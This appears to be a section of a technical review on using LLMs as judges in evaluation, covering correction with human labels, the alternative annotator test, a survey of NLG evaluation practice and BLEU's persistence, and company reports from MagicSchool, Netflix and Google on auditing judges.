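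The theorem assumes that scores are pass/fail, that people label a random sample of the answers, and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A judge can save more labels where checking is easier, as it often is for a proof or a program, or where the model is much weaker than the judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises to 75% of the labels. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts also helps somewhat, although a version of the same limit still applies to PPI.

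In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2023 and 2024, using a model as a judge could have saved less than half of the human labels at best, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges have improved a great deal since then, but so have the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on which of the two makes more mistakes. A laboratory whose newest model is better than any available judge should still expect to need at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge.

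The proof holds whether the judge is an LLM, exact match, BLEU with a pass threshold, or crowdworkers standing in for experts.

### When an LLM may replace a human rater

Some researchers want to use an LLM's labels directly, without correcting them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether that is justified. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

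1. The people and the LLM label the same items.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each item, the evaluator checks whether the LLM's label or that person's label is closer to the labels of the remaining people.
3. The evaluator computes the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
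4. A statistical test checks whether the LLM's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the LLM is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and adjusts the results for having run several tests.
6. The winning rate is the share of people against whom the LLM passes. If it is at least 0.5, the LLM may replace a human rater.

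Suppose that on 100 items the LLM is closer to the group on 15, an expert is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the LLM's share is 0.80 and the expert's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the LLM wins even though the expert was closer more often. With an allowance of 0.1, the result is not significant and the LLM loses. With three raters, a winning rate of 0.67 therefore means that the LLM was acceptably close to two of them, after an allowance for its price. It doesn't mean that the LLM is right 67% of the time or better than two-thirds of people.

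Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompt, but none passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time. No LLM passed on SummEval's news summaries until the prompt included four worked examples. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

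The test requires people to label the same items, which many annotation projects avoid because it costs more. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall too much. About 100 items are often enough, and LLMs passed in about half of the setups.

Strong disagreement among the human raters makes both a pass and a fail hard to interpret. In the original test, it usually makes the LLM fail, because nobody is consistently close to the group. The ideal LLM for this test always gives the majority's label, so it passes even if it repeats the majority's mistakes. The test also doesn't check whether the LLM's errors favour one system over another, so an LLM can pass and still rank the systems in the wrong order.

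### Unclear criteria and biased human labels

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth. If crowdworkers reward confident answers, PPI will correct a judge's scores towards that preference and put a narrow confidence interval around the result. On SummEval, where the experts' and crowdworkers' ratings were almost unrelated, the same method would give two different "unbiased" estimates of the same summariser's quality, depending on which group's labels it used. More labels from either group would make its estimate more precise without bringing the two closer together.

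Sometimes nobody has decided what the label should measure. If half the raters think a tactful email about a moved meeting must include an apology and half think an apology is excessive, the true pass rate depends on whom the evaluator hires. The same problem arises with length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing the effect of length from a judge's choices helped on LLMBar, where padding didn't earn better human labels, but hurt on SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores.

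The judge's error rates can also change after the evaluator measures them. A sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 describe the judge's performance on one sample of answers. If a developer then trains a model on the judge's scores, the judge's specificity can fall for that model alone, as in the example where the ranking flipped. Only new human labels on that model's answers would reveal the drop.

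## Surveys of research practice and reports from deployed systems

Correcting an LLM judge's errors requires human labels, but most researchers who use these judges don't report comparing them with such labels. By 2025, LLM judges appeared in more papers on text generation than human evaluation did, while BLEU still appeared in most papers on translation. Companies also run LLM judges on large volumes of text, and a few have published what went wrong. Surveys and company reports describe what people do, so a method's popularity in them doesn't show that it is accurate.

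### How the largest survey counted

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,171 papers from four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open-weight LLMs read each paper and answered four yes/no questions: whether it dealt with generating text, whether it used automatic metrics, whether it used LLM judges, and whether it used human evaluation. The majority answer stood unless a fourth model corrected it after checking the full text. Yang and colleagues then kept the 30 most common tasks with open-ended output, which left 3,334 papers. They excluded code generation and mathematics because those results can be checked without judging the text.

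Eleven researchers checked the method by annotating 110 papers. The LLMs' final answers about LLM judges matched the researchers' on 95% of papers, and their answers about human evaluation matched on 90%. Two researchers matched each other about as often (89% and 92%). Answers about automatic metrics matched on only 75% of papers, mostly because the LLMs had counted some papers as text generation when the researchers hadn't. The later selection of tasks removed many of those papers.

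Learned metrics were harder to distinguish from LLM judges, and even the human annotators sometimes disagreed. MetricX-25, for example, is an LLM with a small scoring network on top and could plausibly count as either.

### What the papers used

About 95% of the 3,334 papers used automatic metrics. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

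Evaluation methods changed least in translation research. Only 26% of translation papers included human evaluation, and almost none used LLM judges before 2025. BLEU appeared in 88.6% of translation papers in 2020 and 61.8% in 2025, when COMET appeared in 39.0%. BLEU was also the most common automatic metric in dialogue papers, even though two good replies to the same message can have no words in common.

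The two trends suggest that judges are replacing human raters. Yang and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates how each feature of a paper changes the chance that the paper includes human evaluation, holding the other features constant.

| Feature of the paper | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an LLM judge | 1.28 | 1.16 to 1.41 |
| From 2025 (compared with 2020) | 0.86 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
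| Summarisation | 1.15 | 1.02 to 1.30 |
| Dialogue | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.31 |
| Question answering | 0.51 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Translation | 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.56 |

Papers with an LLM judge were 28% more likely to include human evaluation than similar papers without one. Yang and colleagues conclude that judges are not a substitute for people, but this is a stronger claim than the regression supports. Researchers who study open-ended answers have more reason to use both, and the four task categories account for this only roughly. The regression also doesn't measure the amount of human evaluation, so a team that once had people rate 1,000 answers and now has them rate 50 to check a judge counts the same in both cases.

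### How often researchers check their judges

Of the 3,334 papers, 679 used LLM judges, and 433 of those also had human evaluation. Researchers explicitly compared the judge with people in 254 papers, which is about 37% of the papers that used LLM judges and 59% of those that also had human evaluation.

| Group of papers | Number | Share that compared a judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| All papers analysed | 3,334 | 7.6% |
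| Papers with an LLM judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers with an LLM judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

Yang and colleagues give their lowest figure, "fewer than 8%", in the abstract. It exaggerates the problem because most of the 3,334 papers had no judge to check. The 37.4% figure is more useful because it covers only papers that used a judge. They also report that 16% of all 2025 papers made the comparison. Since 46% of that year's papers used a judge, about 35% of the papers that could have made the comparison did so, which is no better than the rate across all years.

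Many authors could have made the comparison with little extra work. Among the 179 papers that used both human evaluation and an LLM judge but didn't compare them, 76% had people and the judge rate at least one of the same qualities. The alternative annotator test usually needs only 50 to 100 items. Some authors may have relied on earlier studies that validated the same judge. But GPT-4o's agreement with people ranged from strong to worse than chance across the JUDGE-BENCH datasets, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a judge will do well on another.

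Human annotators extracted the results from 70 of the papers that compared LLM judges with people. The median correlation between the two was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with large differences between studies. LLM judges may be bad at assessing these two qualities, or there may have been little left to detect, since almost everything a recent LLM writes is fluent and small differences are easily lost in the noise of human ratings. Because the 70 papers used different judges, texts and raters, the results don't show which explanation is right.

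Yang and colleagues had people copy out the results because their LLMs missed most of them. In a subset of these comparisons, people found an average of 13.9 results per paper and the LLM found 4.3. The conversion from PDF had destroyed many of the tables, where authors usually put correlations for individual criteria, but overall figures in the text survived. Readers who skip the tables are therefore likely to get too favourable an impression of the judges.

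### Why BLEU persists

Yang and colleagues attribute the continued use of overlap metrics to "metric inertia", or habit. Their best evidence is a manual check of 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers. Both annotators found a stated purpose, such as measuring fluency or factual accuracy, for only 21% of these mentions, and for only 12% of the mentions of BLEU. Where researchers did state a purpose for BLEU, it was to measure coherence in one paper, retained content in another and relevance in another. It's hard to believe they all chose BLEU because it suited the quality they wanted to measure.

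There are also practical reasons to report BLEU, such as comparability with old results. If nobody kept an older system's translations, its published BLEU score may be the only thing left to compare a new system with. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping BLEU for this purpose alone. However, the comparison only works if both teams used the same test set and split words in the same way. Each new paper that reports BLEU also gives later papers a reason to report it, so this reason for keeping BLEU never goes away.

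Cost is a good reason to prefer BLEU to human raters, and it may be a reason to prefer BLEU to a commercial LLM when tests are very frequent. But cost doesn't explain why researchers prefer BLEU to BERTScore, which took only ten seconds longer on a test set of about 3,000 sentences.

Yang and colleagues partly attribute the continued use of overlap metrics to old datasets that have only one reference for each input. An overlap score is the easiest metric to compute on such datasets. But BLEU is most likely to give a low score to a good paraphrase when there is only one reference, so this reason doesn't justify the practice.

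Determinism is a stronger reason to use traditional metrics. BLEU gives the same text the same score every time if the reference and settings stay the same. Scale AI's *smoothing out llm variance* reports that the same test with LLM judges could give results that differed by 10% to 15% between days. A developer who changed a prompt overnight couldn't tell a real 5% gain from a change in the judge. But this argument supports any fixed scorer, and a learned metric with a recorded software version, or an open-weight judge that the developer runs locally, comes close to being one.

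BLEU is easiest to defend as a regression test, a check that engineers rerun after every change to see whether they have broken something. If an engineer updates part of a translation system and its BLEU score on a fixed test set drops from 35 to 22, something has almost certainly gone wrong. The engineer can conclude this without believing that BLEU measures quality. The test takes almost no time or compute and will work the same way in five years. It can't be the only test, because it would miss an error as small as a single "Monday" in place of "Friday". Its value as a regression test also doesn't justify a researcher's claim that a system translates better because its score rose by half a point.

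The survey cannot show how much of BLEU's remaining use is harmless. Yang and colleagues call overlap metrics "primary indicators", but they recorded only which metrics each paper used, not which ones its conclusions depended on. Their advice to use COMET or MetricX-25 as the main metric for translation is also open to question, because COMET-22 and MetricX-25 both ranked systems less accurately than BLEU at WMT25.

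### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for pupils. LLM judges, which the company calls evaluators, read samples of the output afterwards and flag problems for human analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that most of these flags were wrong. In six months, the evaluators made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures, but a second LLM judge confirmed only 6% of those failures. In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff then spent time establishing that the products had not become less accurate.

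Rohlfs and colleagues reworked 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one type of failure, such as a mathematical error or a poor response to a child in distress. They made three kinds of change:

- Repeated judging. The same model judges a response up to five times, and the evaluator raises a flag only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most responses need only one call.
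- Different judge models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been the judge for all 21 evaluators. It kept 12 of them, eight moved to GPT-5.4, including those for mathematical errors and cut-off responses, and one moved to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Softer rubrics. Under the old rubric for flattery, three phrases of praise close together could fail a reply. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also have displaced the teaching.

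They then ran the old and new versions on 2,482 artificial test cases, and on a separate set of 570 severe failures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were correct) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by evaluator | 73.3% to 100% | 100% |

A precision of 0.6% makes the old evaluators look less accurate than they were. The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on 2,482 cases, and 3,978 of these were false flags, a false-alarm rate of about 7.6%. That rate would be tolerable if a third of the responses were bad, but real failures were so rare that false flags outnumbered correct ones by about 166 to 1. The new false-alarm rate is about 0.09%, but half of the flags are still wrong.

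The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues checked the old evaluators' flags with fixed rules and human review, and the new evaluators' flags entirely by hand. If the rules dismissed some real failures, the reported precision of the old evaluators is too low. The researchers also chose the new settings on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the result, so the new evaluators may do worse on other cases. The perfect score on severe failures is partly due to how those cases were selected, because a case was included only if human reviewers and several LLM judges had agreed it was a failure.

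The softer rubrics also changed what counts as a failure. The evaluator for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of the test cases before the changes and 0.12% of the same answers afterwards. Some of those answers may have been a little shallow, but the company decided that its analysts shouldn't spend time on them. That decision is reasonable, but the lower rate doesn't show that the evaluator became more accurate. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new evaluators miss. Rohlfs and colleagues say their approach would be unsuitable for moderating live conversations, which a separate system does.

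Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, but they believe that the rubrics made the most difference. In an early trial on three evaluators, going from one run to three with the same rubric cut the number of flags by only about 40%. If the false alarms had been independent, requiring three in a row would have removed nearly all of them, so the judge was mostly making the same mistakes on each run. The reading-level evaluator went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none with a single run, so repetition can't explain that drop.

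In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET, an educational technology centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 LLMs assess feedback on faulty Python programs. The judges tended to accept invalid feedback, and the best voting rule rejected feedback if at least four of them objected. This rule cut the largest error from 17.6% to 2.8%, while a majority vote only reduced it to 14.8%. A team therefore needs some human labels to find out which way its judges err before choosing a voting rule.

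A company's own report can establish that a problem occurs, such as a vendor's upgrade suddenly making a judge unusable. It can't show how common the problem is, because companies choose what to publish, and it is weak evidence that a remedy will work elsewhere. Outsiders can't repeat MagicSchool's test because the company keeps its full rubrics secret. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and report five other instruction-following evaluators that they couldn't make precise enough to use.

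FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's own account, reports that an LLM judge checks short explanations of why Netflix recommends a film. People rescore about 300 of these explanations a week, and a person has to approve any change to the rubric. The account gives no figures for the effect on viewing.

### Google's advice on auditing a judge

In October 2026, Google published its own advice for companies that rely on LLM judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes three parts:

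1. Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa.
3. Use several judges. Each should score a single criterion, and at least two different models should score the same output.

The comparison with human experts matters most. GPT-4.1 mini would have passed the stability check in the customer-service test, even though its verdicts were barely better than chance. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found a similar problem in judges that checked whether AI tools for human resources had followed instructions. The judges' verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but for instructions that involved counting, the stability of their reasoning was as low as about 19% because they invented numbers.

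Giving each judge model one criterion should stop polished writing from raising the score for accuracy. In an example from *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a Chrome for Developers course for web developers, the motto "Lift big or be a loser" passes as suitable for an aggressive gym brand because a separate judge checks whether it is toxic. The course also recommends pass/fail verdicts over numerical scores, and simple rules wherever an answer can be checked exactly.

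Google suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. This approach is riskier because judges from different model families share some mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026), an article from Amazon, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, but this weighting can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

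Other guidance covers many of the same topics. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* tells customers to use human ratings as the standard, and its *Configure a judge model* describes a setting that swaps the order of two answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the research organisation RAND has released for testing judges.

Comparing a judge with people is difficult when failures are as rare as MagicSchool's. At 43 confirmed failures in about 52,000 verdicts, a random sample of 300 would usually contain none, and kappa would be almost useless for showing whether the judge can recognise one. Checking the flagged outputs is quicker, but it measures only the judge's precision. To estimate what the judge misses, people also have to read many outputs that it passed, nearly all of which will be fine.
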